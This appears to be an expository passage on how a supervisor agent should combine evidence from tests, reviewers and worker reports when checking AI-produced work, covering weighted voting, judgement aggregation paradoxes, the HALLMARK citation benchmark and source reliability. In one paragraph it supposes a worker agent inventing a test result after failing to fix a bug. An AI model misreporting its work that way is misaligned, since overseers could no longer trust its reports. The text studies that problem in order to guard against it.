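The same arithmetic can show in advance that a set of checks is too weak for its purpose. The best possible result from these three checks is that the tests pass, the reviewer has no objection and the worker reports success. From even prior odds, this gives a probability of only 0.87 that the patch is sound. The supervisor could accept a change to the payment system on these checks only if at least 73% of incoming patches were sound. Otherwise it would need further evidence, such as a second, different set of tests.

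### When a majority vote is enough

Panels of judges often simply take a vote, and the classic argument in favour is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers. Suppose that every judge is right with the same probability p, that p is greater than 1/2, and that the judges are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises as the panel grows (counting odd numbers only, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. For three judges, it is

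p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

because either all three are right or exactly two are. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, the majority of seven 71%, and the majority of 101 about 98%. If p is below 1/2, a larger panel does worse, and its probability of being right approaches 0.

Judges who never communicate may still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that they can make the same mistake because they have seen the same misleading evidence. Their votes may be independent given that evidence, but then each judge is probably wrong more often than right, which violates the other assumption, that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. The two assumptions are therefore rarely plausible together in a realistic case. A later section covers how much correlated errors weaken a panel.

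The assumption of equal ability is easier to drop. Suppose that a judge is right with probability p, whether the claim is true or false. The judge's vote for the claim then has a likelihood ratio of p / (1 − p), and a vote against it has the inverse ratio. The judge's vote should therefore count with a weight of

w = log(p / (1 − p))

Nitzan and Paroush derived this weight in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman reached the same result in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984) and found that researchers in pattern recognition already knew the mathematics. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out that the same rule is behind the "naive Bayes" classifier. No other rule is right more often if the judges are independent, their accuracies are known, both answers are equally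 likely beforehand and both errors are equally bad.

| Accuracy of the judge | Weight of the vote |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

One judge who is right 90% of the time outweighs three who are right 60% of the time, since the log odds are 2.20 for the better judge and only 0.41 for each of the others. If the better judge accepts a claim and the other three reject it, the odds in its favour are 9 × (2/3)³, or about 2.7 to 1. The probability that the claim is true is then 0.73, although a majority vote would reject it. It would take six of the weaker judges, all agreeing, to outweigh the better one.

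A panel should still count the votes of its weaker members. Shapley and Grofman consider a panel of five, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. Following one of the best judges gives 90.0% correct decisions, a simple majority gives 87.7%, and optimally weighted votes give 92.7%. With the optimal weights, the two best judges decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't.

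A small change in one judge's accuracy can change the best rule for the whole panel. If three judges have accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the third should decide alone. If the first improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule, because the first two together now outweigh the third. The other two judges' weights stay the same, since each judge's weight depends only on that judge's own accuracy. An engineer can therefore add a judge to a panel without recalculating the other weights, as long as the judges are independent.

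If one answer is more likely beforehand, or one error is worse than the other, the weights stay the same but the share of the total weight needed to accept rises above or falls below half. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984), Nitzan and Paroush worked out how the judges' abilities and the decision maker's preferences determine whether to use a simple majority, a single expert, a weighted vote or a vote biased towards one answer.

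*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan et al., 2025) extends the proof to language models answering multiple-choice questions. If the K options appear in random order, a model with accuracy p gets the weight log((K − 1)p / (1 − p)). A simple majority is optimal when all the models are equally accurate. In a simulation with two options and four independent models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the majority was right on 85.1% of questions, the best model on 90.3%, and the optimally weighted vote on 91.4%. The weighted vote gains little over the best model because it differs from that model's answer only when the other three all disagree with it.

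### Where a single accuracy figure goes wrong

The voting weight assumes that a judge is as accurate on true claims as on false ones, but the accuracy of the three sources in the running example differs between the two. With equal numbers of sound and faulty patches, the tests are right 82.5% of the time, the reviewer 70% and the worker's report 54.5%. A supervisor that converted these figures into voting weights would calculate a probability of 0.71 that the bug is fixed, instead of the correct 0.54, and would accept the patch for the prototype.

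A judge who is usually wrong can still be useful, because the formula gives that judge a negative weight, which reverses the vote. Li (2026) points out in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that a judge who is right 30% of the time carries as much information as one who is right 70% of the time. Only a judge who is right exactly half the time contributes nothing.

Li also tried the weights on real AI judges, estimating each judge's accuracy from half of the examples and testing on the other half. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one answer is objectively better, an unweighted majority vote of 38 judges picked the better answer 70.4% of the time. Log-odds weights raised this to 73.9%, but keeping only the three most accurate judges and weighting their votes in nearly the same way gave 80.3%. On RewardBench, with 2,985 pairs and 104 judges, the same three methods gave 90.2%, 93.6%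 and 95.7%.

Dropping the weaker judges could not have helped if the judges had been independent and their accuracies exactly known. It did help, probably because many of the judges belonged to the same model families and shared errors. Errors in the estimated accuracies may also have contributed. On JudgeBench, the weighted panel picked the right answer more often than the simple majority, but its probabilities were badly overconfident. Its log loss, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 1.231, compared with 0.693 for always answering "50%" and 0.568 for using the share of votes as the probability. A checker that uses the formula's output as a probability therefore needs to test that output against known cases.

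### Why adding up points fails

Many systems add up points for each source that supports a claim and accept the claim if the total reaches a fixed number. Fraud detectors and diagnostic panels often work this way. *Split the Labor* (Zhelun Wu, 2026) shows that the meaning of the total depends on the number of sources consulted. Two supporting sources out of three are much better evidence than two out of six, because in the second case four sources assessed the claim and did not support it.

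Suppose that each source asserts the claim with probability a if it is true and b if it is false, and that the sources are independent given the truth. If k of n sources assert the claim and the rest stay silent, then

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + k × log(a / b) + (n − k) × log((1 − a) / (1 − b))

The last term is negative for any source that asserts true claims more often than false ones. Wu uses the example of a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and a prior probability of 0.2. The prior odds are 1 to 4, each assertion multiplies them by 4.5, and each silence divides them by 8. With exactly two assertions, the probability falls quickly as the number of sources grows:

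| Sources consulted | Silent sources | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.001 |

A rule that accepts any claim with two assertions treats all five cases alike. In effect, it lowers its standard of proof each time the system consults another source. Wu calls this count-scale drift. If the rule requires m assertions, the posterior log-odds at which it accepts are

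T(n) = prior log-odds + m × (A − D) + n × D

where A is the log likelihood ratio of an assertion and D, which is negative, is that of a silence. Each additional source lowers the standard by the size of D. The drift is faster with better sources, because silence from a source that rarely misses anything is strong evidence against the claim. If the number of sources hardly varies, it does little damage.

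Using the share of supporting sources instead of their number doesn't solve the problem, because the same share can give very different probabilities. With Wu's rates, two assertions out of three give a probability of 0.39, four out of six give 0.62, and twenty out of thirty give more than 0.999.

Sources of unequal reliability add another problem. For each source, the relevant quantity is the gain, A − D, which is how much higher the log-odds are if the source asserts the claim than if it stays silent. Wu takes three grades of source with these rates and gives them points of the kind that engineers set by hand:

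| Grade | a | b | Gain | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.20 | 0.3 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5.89 | 1.0 |

A better source never gets fewer points than a worse one, but the points aren't proportional to the gains, so the totals can rank claims in the wrong order. Suppose a system consults two weak sources and one medium source about each of two claims, with even prior odds. Both weak sources assert the first claim and the medium source is silent, so the claim gets 0.6 points and has a probability of 0.45. Only the medium source asserts the second claim, which gets 0.3 points and has a probability of 0.59. Moving the cutoff can't fix the ranking, because any cutoff that accepts the second claim also accepts the first, which is less likely to be true.

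Drift disappears when silence carries no information, as when a detector can only confirm a claim, or when a search never returned a passage and so nobody consulted it. In these cases D is 0, and with Wu's rates two assertions give a probability of 0.84 however many other sources exist. Unequal sources still need the right weights. A supervisor therefore has to know why a source said nothing. A reviewer's silence is evidence for the patch only if the reviewer read the changed file and found no fault. A source that names a different answer has usually given stronger evidence against the claim than one that declined to answer, and Wu recommends estimating separate rates for these two responses.

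The repair is to replace the points with log likelihood ratios, count informative silences, add the prior log-odds and compare the result with a fixed threshold. Wu derived this mathematically but did not test it. The system in the paper reads up to 25 records about a case to identify the reason for its outcome, and it still adds up hand-set points. None of the experiments compares combining rules. If drift matters in practice, the system's assertions should be right less often in cases with many records, after allowing for how common each outcome is in those cases. Wu notes that the stored data would permit this check but has not run it.

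### Noisy-OR

Another common rule, noisy-OR, treats every assertion as a separate way for the claim to be true. If assertion i is enough to make the claim true with probability q_i, then

P(H) = 1 − (1 − q1) × (1 − q2) × (1 − q3) × ...

With every q at 0.5, one assertion gives a probability of 0.5, two give 0.75 and three give 0.875. The log-odds rise by 1.10 with the second assertion, 0.85 with the third and 0.76 with the fourth. Under Bayes' rule, equally reliable independent assertions would each add the same amount. Wu regards the shrinking steps as a safeguard, because many unreliable assertions can't push the probability to certainty. The safeguard is weak, since the steps in this example never fall below 0.69 and ten assertions already give a probability of 0.999.

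Noisy-OR also has no term for a silent source, an objection or a base rate. Two assertions at 0.5 give 0.75 whether the system consulted three sources or six. The rule suits cases where any one of several things could make the claim true. If a patch changes three functions and each has an independent 10% chance of containing a fault, the chance that the patch contains at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. When three reviewers report the same suspected fault, they give evidence about a single fact, so the supervisor should add their log likelihood ratios instead.

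## Can correct findings on every part add up to a wrong verdict?

The sums in the previous section apply to a single question, such as whether the bug is fixed, but many verdicts depend on several questions. A team may accept a patch only if its tests are adequate and the change is correct. VeriCUA counts a run as a success only if the agent met every mandatory requirement. A checker can handle each part properly and still reach the wrong verdict. A panel can endorse every part of a patch even though most of its members would reject the patch as a whole, and a long list of requirements can easily contain one failure even if each requirement is almost certainly satisfied.

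### Three reviewers and two conditions

Suppose that three reviewers judge a patch under the team's rule:

| Reviewer | Are the tests adequate? | Is the change correct? | Approve the patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every reviewer has applied the rule correctly. Two of the three find the tests adequate and two find the change correct, so a supervisor that counts votes on each condition approves the patch. A supervisor that counts votes on the patch itself rejects it, because only reviewer A would approve.

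Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of a defendant who is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. It also shows that every condition can win a majority even when all the voters reject the conclusion. With three conditions and three voters, this happens when each voter doubts a different condition, so each condition wins by two votes to one.

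The paradox is not especially rare. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated that its probability is 9% with three voters and 22% with eleven, if voters answer independently and are equally likely to give any of the four combinations of answers. List also cites a 1990 California referendum on three related environmental propositions, in which fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had chosen the winning combination of answers.

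Numerical scores have the same problem. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. Each expert's GDP figure is the product of their other two figures. The median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker and 26 million workers, which multiply to 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. Using averages instead of medians also produces a mismatch. A supervisor that takes the median of several models' scores, both for each requirement and for the work as a whole, can therefore end up with an overall score that doesn't follow from the median scores for the requirements.

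### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule can't remove the conflict entirely. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. It assumes that each person's own judgements are consistent and complete, and that each person accepts whatever follows from them. No rule can guarantee the same for the group's judgements while also meeting three conditions:

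- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rational individual judgements.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which view.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on a claim depends only on people's judgements on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

For three reviewers, the proof is short. Anonymity and systematicity mean that whether the group accepts a claim depends only on how many reviewers support it. In the table, "the tests are adequate", "the change is correct" and "these are not both true" each have two supporters. If two supporters are enough, the group accepts all three claims and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, the group doesn't accept "these are not both true", so it has to accept that both are true, and therefore that the tests are adequate. But that claim has only two supporters, which contradicts the assumption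 that two are not enough.

Each way of avoiding the conflict means giving up a requirement. A group can give one member the final say, which violates anonymity. It can vote only on the conditions and derive the verdict from them, which violates systematicity. Or it can hope that its members' views are aligned closely enough to prevent the conflict, which means giving up universal domain.

A group can also leave some questions open. List and Pettit report that a group deciding k claims never contradicts itself if it accepts a claim only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members support it. The patch involves three claims (adequate tests, a correct change, and both together), so more than two thirds of the reviewers must agree, which means all three. They aren't unanimous about anything in the table, so the supervisor would abstain and perhaps escalate the case to a person. That's reasonable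 for one disputed patch, but a supervisor that abstains whenever reviewers disagree won't get much done.

### Voting on the parts or on the whole

Most panels choose between two methods. In the premise-based procedure, the panel votes on each condition, then applies the rule to the results to reach a verdict. In the conclusion-based procedure, each member applies the rule privately and the panel votes on the verdict.

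Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, asked which procedure finds the truth more often, and published a longer version as *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006). Their model extends Condorcet's theorem. Each voter judges each condition correctly with the same probability p, independently of the other voters and of the other condition. With three reviewers and p = 0.7, their formulas give these chances of a correct verdict:

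| The patch | Votes on each condition | Votes on the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one holds | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither holds | 95.3% | 97.7% |

Reviewers approve more sound patches when they vote on each condition than when they vote on the patch as a whole, but they also approve more faulty ones. Reviewers who vote on the patch approve it only if they think both conditions hold, and a reviewer who is right about each condition 70% of the time is right about both only 49% of the time. This makes approval hard to get whether or not the patch is sound.

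The better choice therefore depends on the base rate. If each condition holds for half of the incoming patches, the two procedures are about equally accurate (80.7% and 80.9%). If each holds for 80%, voting on the conditions is right 69.7% of the time and voting on the patch 63.3%. Bovens and Rabinowicz found that voting on the conditions is usually more accurate, but that voting on the conclusion can win when the voters are few and not very competent and the conclusion is rarely true. The choice also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For the payment system, where a false acceptance is far more harmful than a false rejection, voting on the patch may be better even though it rejects half of the sound patches.

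Some of these correct verdicts are reached for the wrong reasons. A panel may reject a patch because it thinks the change is wrong, when the change is fine and the fault is in the tests. Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that if only verdicts reached for the right reasons count, voting on the conditions is always at least as good as voting on the verdict, and better whenever a voter's errors on the two conditions are at least partly independent. The reasons matter when a supervisor sends its objections back to the worker, because a wrong objection makes the worker repair the wrong thing.

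Adding reviewers can make the conclusion-based procedure worse. List shows that when both conditions hold and p is above 0.5 but below about 0.707 (the square root of 0.5), the probability that the panel approves the sound patch falls towards 0 as the panel grows, while under the premise-based procedure it rises towards 1. The required accuracy rises with the number of conditions. With ten conditions, each reviewer must be right about each one more than 93.3% of the time, or a large enough panel will almost certainly reject sound work. List notes that these results depend on the independence assumption. If reviewers who are right about one condition are always right about the others, the two procedures never disagree.

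The premise-based procedure has its own weakness, because its verdict can depend on how finely the question is divided. Suppose the tests are adequate if either the old tests or the new ones cover the change. One reviewer thinks the old tests do, another thinks the new ones do, and the third thinks neither does. A vote on "the tests are adequate" passes by two to one, while separate votes on the old tests and the new tests both fail by two to one. Bovens and Rabinowicz give an abstract example of this kind and leave the problem open. If a supervisor works from a rubric, whoever writes the rubric can therefore change verdicts just by splitting or merging requirements.

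### The conjunction problem

A single checker can't disagree with itself in this way, but its doubts about the parts can still add up. Suppose a piece of work has to meet ten requirements, and the checker is correctly 95% sure of each. If the requirements are independent, the probability that the work meets all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A checker whose stated standard is 95% would accept this work if it applied that standard to each requirement separately, even though it should be only about 60% sure of the whole. To be 95% sure of the whole, it would have to be about 99.5% sure of each requirement.

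The figure of 0.60 depends on the failures being independent. If failures tend to occur together, the probability that everything is in order can be as high as 0.95. If they never occur together, it is only 0.50. Even with correct probabilities for all ten parts, a checker can't calculate the probability that everything is in order without some knowledge of how failures cluster.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made this problem famous in law with *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). In a civil case, the claimant has to prove each element of the claim on the balance of probabilities, which most lawyers read as a probability above 0.5. Suppose the evidence makes it 0.7 probable that there was a contract and 0.6 probable that the defendant broke it. The claimant has proved both elements. But if they are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.42, so the court finds for the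 claimant even though the claim is probably false.

One reply is that the elements of a case are seldom independent, since the same witness often supports several of them. With these figures, the probability of both could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, so this reply works for some cases and not for others.

Cohen concluded that legal proof doesn't use ordinary probability. On his account, the strength of a proof depends on how many relevant challenges it has survived, and a combination of claims is as strong as its weakest member. This removes the paradox, but it doesn't help a supervisor that has to weigh how much harm each kind of error would do, because that calculation requires a probability.

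Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen, in *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation* (2008), argue that courts compare whole explanations instead of multiplying elements. Edward Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, puts a similar idea in terms of probability, by comparing the claimant's story with each rival story separately. In the contract example, there are four stories:

| Story | Probability |
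|---|---|
| There was a contract, and the defendant broke it | 0.42 |
| There was a contract, and the defendant kept to it | 0.28 |
| There was no contract, but the conduct would have broken one | 0.18 |
| Neither element is true | 0.12 |

The claimant has the most probable story and wins. This may suit a court, which has to find for one side or the other. But the claim is more likely false than true, because the other three stories have a combined probability of 0.58. A supervisor that accepts a faulty patch faces the consequences whichever fault it has, so it should compare the probability of the whole claim with its threshold. Comparing complete explanations is more useful when the supervisor has to work out what went wrong.

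### What each rule does to errors

Systems that combine several checks often use a simpler rule. Two common ones are to reject if any check fails and to reject only if all of them fail. Suppose that five independent lookups search for a record, that each one misses a valid record 20% of the time, and that each fails to find an invalid one 70% of the time:

| Rule | Valid records flagged | Invalid records let through |
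|---|---|---|
| Flag if any lookup misses | 67% | 0.2% |
| Flag if at least three miss | 6% | 16% |
| Flag only if all five miss | 0.03% | 83% |

The any-failure rule rejects a record if any of its five lookups fails, so false alarms accumulate. If each lookup independently passes a valid record 80% of the time, the rule wrongly rejects 67% of valid records (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67). The consensus rule rejects a record only if all five lookups fail, so oversights accumulate in the same way. Adding a sixth lookup would make the any-failure rule stricter and the consensus rule more lenient.

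*Reasoning Jury* (2026) found a similar pattern with real models, using panels of language models that independently flag steps in a piece of reasoning. When a step counted as flagged only if more than half of the panel had cited it, 86% to 93% of the four mixed panels' flags were right, but the panels caught only 38% to 63% of the steps they should have flagged.

The any-failure rule makes sense when a false alarm does little harm. *AgentV-RL* (2026) runs a forward and a backward check on each solution and accepts it only if it passes both. A solution that fails either check goes back for revision, so a false alarm adds some work but doesn't discard a sound answer. When choosing the best of several solutions, the system averages the two confidence scores instead.

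Averaging is one of several ways to combine graded scores, and they can disagree sharply. Here are three pieces of work, with a probability for each requirement:

| Scores | Minimum | Product | Geometric mean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten requirements at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Nine at 0.99 and one at 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Three at 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

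In the second row, the work has probably missed a requirement but still averages 0.91. *Visual Jev Rewards* (2026), which averages a verifier's scores for generated images, acknowledges that high scores on other conditions can partly compensate for failure on a critical one. Its average also gives extra weight to anything that comes up in several questions. A weighted sum can give the critical requirement more weight, but enough high scores elsewhere can still make up for failing it unless that weight is very large.

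The minimum catches a single bad score but ignores how many doubtful ones there are. Ten requirements at 0.85 get the same score as three, although the probability that the work meets all of them is 0.20 with ten and 0.61 with three. The minimum also depends entirely on one score, so a mistakenly low one can make sound work fail. *SCAN* (2025) mainly uses the minimum to choose between solutions whose steps a model has scored. It got better results by adding up the minimum scores of solutions with the same final answer and choosing the answer with the highest total.

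If the requirements are independent and the scores are accurate probabilities, the product is the probability that every requirement is met. Multiplying also magnifies any systematic error in the scores. If the true probabilities in the first row are 0.98 and the scorer is slightly too pessimistic, the product is 0.60 when it should be 0.82.

The geometric mean corrects for the number of steps, which helps in ranking solutions of different lengths, but it is no longer the probability that the whole solution is right. *Grounding the Score* (2026) chose it because it is sensitive to any low-scoring step. The effect can be small. In the second row, a score of 0.20 on one requirement out of ten still leaves a mean of 0.84.

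### HALLMARK

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measures how much the choice of rule matters when the evidence stays the same. It studies hallucinated citations, which are references that a language model has invented or garbled. An audit of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 found such references in 53, and conferences now screen submissions with automatic checkers.

The benchmark contains 2,526 bibliography entries, of which 1,036 are valid. Most of the valid ones come from papers at five machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The other 1,490 have errors of 14 types, from a made-up identifier to a real paper with the wrong authors. Kim and colleagues produced most of these by altering real entries, prompting language models and writing deceptive entries by hand, and took 108 from real documents. Each entry also has labels for six tests, such as whether the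 title exists and whether the authors match, so a citation can be invalid even if it passes most of the tests.

Language models that checked entries from memory wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of the valid ones in the main set of 1,119 entries. Giving a model up to five database lookups helped it catch more hallucinations but did not solve false alarms. With lookups, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the hallucinated entries, up from 84%, but its false positive rate also rose, from 41% to 48%. The models tended to flag an entry as soon as one database returned no match, although real papers are often missing from one database or another.

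To isolate the rule, Kim and colleagues took the language model out. A program looked up every entry in three databases (CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv) and counted a database as confirming the entry if it returned a sufficiently similar title. They then applied three rules to the same results:

| Rule | Share of hallucinated entries flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database misses | 0.835 | 0.729 |
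| Flag if at least two miss | 0.417 | 0.201 |
| Flag only if all three miss | 0.251 | 0.049 |

Flagging an entry only when all three databases miss it cuts false alarms by a factor of about 15, but lets through three quarters of the hallucinated entries. Many of those cite a real paper with the wrong venue or a slightly altered title, so a search by title still finds the paper.

The same figures show how much evidence a miss provides. Subtracting each row from the one above gives the share of entries with exactly one or two misses, and dividing the shares gives likelihood ratios:

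| Databases that missed | Share of hallucinated entries | Share of valid entries | Likelihood ratio for hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.165 | 0.271 | 0.61 |
| One | 0.418 | 0.528 | 0.79 |
| Two | 0.166 | 0.152 | 1.09 |
| Three | 0.251 | 0.049 | 5.1 |

Exactly one miss is slightly more common among valid entries than among hallucinated ones, so when the any-miss rule flags an entry for a single miss, it relies on evidence that weakly favours the entry. Only a miss in all three databases counts substantially against an entry, and even that wouldn't justify an accusation in practice. If 2% of citations are hallucinated, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, only about 9% of the entries that all three databases miss would be hallucinated. Of the entries flagged under the any-miss rule, about 2% would be hallucinated.

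These rates come from a simple title match, so a model that reads the search results may do better or worse. Kim and colleagues trust the order of the rules more than the exact figures. The rates also depend on how well the databases cover the material. On a separate set of 341 journal citations that ChatGPT wrote, GPT-5.1 with a citation-checking tool wrongly flagged 4.5% of the valid entries, compared with 47% on the main set. The valid entries in the ChatGPT set were mostly ordinary articles that the databases list correctly.

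Kim and colleagues had to leave out a fourth database, Semantic Scholar, because it rejected their access key. The agents' software had then silently switched to a slower public service with a limit on requests. If a checker treats a failed lookup as "no record found", it counts a technical fault as evidence of fabrication. Under the any-miss rule, one broken connection is enough to flag every valid entry. A supervisor should therefore record "the search failed" and "the search found nothing" as different results.

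The citation-checking tool, bibtex-updater, is Kim and colleagues' own. It combines absence from the databases with a search for contradictions, such as a real title with the wrong authors. They tried several ways of using it with GPT-5.1:

| Arrangement | Share of hallucinated entries flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone | 0.837 | 0.411 |
| The tool alone | 0.820 | 0.051 |
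| GPT-5.1 decides whether to call the tool | 0.980 | 0.470 |
| The tool checks every entry, and GPT-5.1 reads its output | 0.843 | 0.144 |
| The tool decides clear cases and sends the rest to GPT-5.1 | 0.974 | 0.039 |

The last arrangement is a two-stage cascade. The tool marks each entry as verified, hallucinated or uncertain, and the model receives only the uncertain ones, so it can't overrule the tool on the rest. When GPT-5.1 instead read the tool's output for every entry, it had good evidence about each one, yet it wrongly flagged almost four times as many valid entries as the cascade did. The gap was wider on a second set of 831 entries, where the false positive rate was about 26% for GPT-5.1 with the tool's output and 6% for the cascade.

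GPT-5.1 may have contributed very little to the cascade's success. The tool decided 882 of the 1,119 entries and left 237 to GPT-5.1, which flagged 226 and cleared 11. Another version of the cascade used GPT-5.4 and flagged all but one of the 237, because it flagged every entry that neither stage had verified. It caught 99.0% of the hallucinated entries with the same false positive rate of 3.9%. Comparing the two versions' counts shows that at least ten of the 11 entries GPT-5.1 cleared were hallucinated. On this set, flagging every entry the tool couldn't verify would have worked at least as well as asking GPT-5.1.

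However, the tool had an advantage because Kim and colleagues developed it alongside the benchmark, and some of its checks mirror the benchmark's tests. They therefore leave the tool and the cascades out of their ranking and treat their results as an upper limit. Nobody has yet shown that a cascade with an independently built first stage would do as well.

The results also depend on which parts of a citation have to be right. Kim and colleagues count a real paper with the wrong venue as hallucinated, but a conference might regard it as a careless mistake. When they instead counted flags on four such types of error as false accusations, the tool alone outperformed the cascade.

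## How can a checker learn how reliable each source is?

In the running example, the supervisor already knew its sources' error rates. A real checker rarely does, so it has to estimate them from past cases, and often nobody has established the right answers to those cases. It also has to allow for the possibility that a normally reliable source isn't working today.

### A source that may not be working

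Suppose that a report has a likelihood ratio of 100 when its source works. The source always makes the report if the claim is true, and makes it 1% of the time if the claim is false. But there is a 20% chance that the source isn't working and answers at random, half the time in favour of the claim. The report can then arise in two ways:

P(report | true) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

P(report | false) = 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108

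The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.108, or about 8. It falls so far because nearly all the reports in favour of false claims now come from the broken state (0.100 out of 0.108). Even a 2% chance of random answers halves the ratio, from 100 to 50. Making the source more accurate when it works would hardly help, since a source that never erred when working would still have a ratio of only 9. An engineer would do better to test whether the source is working, for instance by giving it a case with a known answer.

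The result also depends on how often a broken source makes this report. If it did so only 5% of the time, the ratio would be 45.

Psychologists call this kind of reasoning cascaded inference, because it passes through at least two steps, from the report to the event and from the event to the claim. David Schum and Wesley DuCharme analysed how a source's reliability limits the impact of its reports in 1971. Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, extended the analysis to several unreliable sources that agree or conflict. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), applied it to court testimony. In the simplest case, a witness reports an event D that bears on a claim H:

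likelihood ratio = [P(D | H) × (h − f) + f] / [P(D | not H) × (h − f) + f]

Here h is the probability that the witness reports D if it happened, and f is the probability that the witness reports it if it didn't.

Suppose tests pass 95% of the time when a bug is fixed and 30% of the time when it isn't. If the supervisor sees them pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.30, or 3.17, which takes even odds to a 0.76 probability that the bug is fixed. Now suppose the supervisor has only the worker's word, and the worker reports a pass 99% of the time when the tests pass and 40% of the time when they fail. The ratio falls to (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.40), or 1.66, and the probability to 0.62.

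Schum and Martin also point out that a witness must be more reliable for a report of a rare event to carry the same weight. If a witness has h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and the event has a probability of 0.40 when the claim is true and 0.10 when it is false, the report has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. If those probabilities are 0.04 and 0.01, the event is still four times as likely when the claim is true, but the report's ratio is only 1.2 because most reports of the event are now false alarms.

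The formula assumes that h and f are the same whether or not H is true. If they differ, the witness's behaviour is itself evidence about H. For example, a worker may be more likely to invent a test result when it has failed to fix the bug, which makes its report weaker evidence than the formula implies.

External auditors face much the same problem as a supervisor agent when they judge the work of a company's own audit staff. *A cascaded inference model for evaluation of the internal audit report* (2001) uses this framework to work out how they should do it.

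### Learning about a source from its reports

A report can change the checker's opinion of its source as well as of the claim. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modelled this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one answers at random. The checker doesn't know which kind it is dealing with. If the checker starts out 80% sure that a source is reliable, and an unreliable source supports the claim half the time, a report in favour of the claim has these effects:

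| Report | Probability of the claim before | Probability of the claim after | Probability that the source is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source supports a plausible claim | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| One source supports a surprising claim | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Two independent sources support the surprising claim | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.55 for each |

A single report confirming a claim raises the checker's trust in the source if the claim's prior probability was above the chance that an unreliable source would confirm it (here 0.5), and lowers that trust if it was below. A second source that agrees restores much of the lost trust, because two sources are more likely to agree if both are reporting the truth.

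If a surprising report leads a checker to lower its estimate of the source's reliability from 80% to 14%, the checker should still use 80% to weigh that report. Using 14% would count the claim's implausibility twice, because the prior odds already include it. The checker should save the new figure for the source's next report on a different claim.

### Counting errors on labelled cases

A checker can measure a source's reliability most directly by collecting cases with known answers and counting the source's errors separately for sound and faulty work. The ratios calculated from these counts are very uncertain when the sample is small.

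Suppose the reviewer objected to 4 of 20 sound patches and 12 of 20 faulty ones. These are the rates in the running example, and they give an objection a likelihood ratio of 0.33. But the ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.86. If the other figures in the example are right, the probability that the bug is fixed could be from 0.31 to 0.75, instead of the 0.54 calculated earlier. With 200 patches of each kind and the same rates, the interval for the ratio would narrow to between 0.25 and 0.45.

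A small sample can also produce an estimated error rate of zero. If a source made no false reports in 20 cases, using that estimate would let a single report from it outweigh all other evidence. A common remedy is to add one imaginary error and one imaginary success before dividing, which makes the rate 1/22, or about 4.5%.

### Estimating reliability without labels

Perhaps surprisingly, a checker can sometimes estimate its sources' accuracy without knowing any of the right answers, from how often the sources agree. Suppose that three judges make errors independently, and that each is equally accurate on true and false claims. Write each judge's accuracy as p and define its edge over guessing as e = 2p − 1. For any two judges,

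2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = e1 × e2

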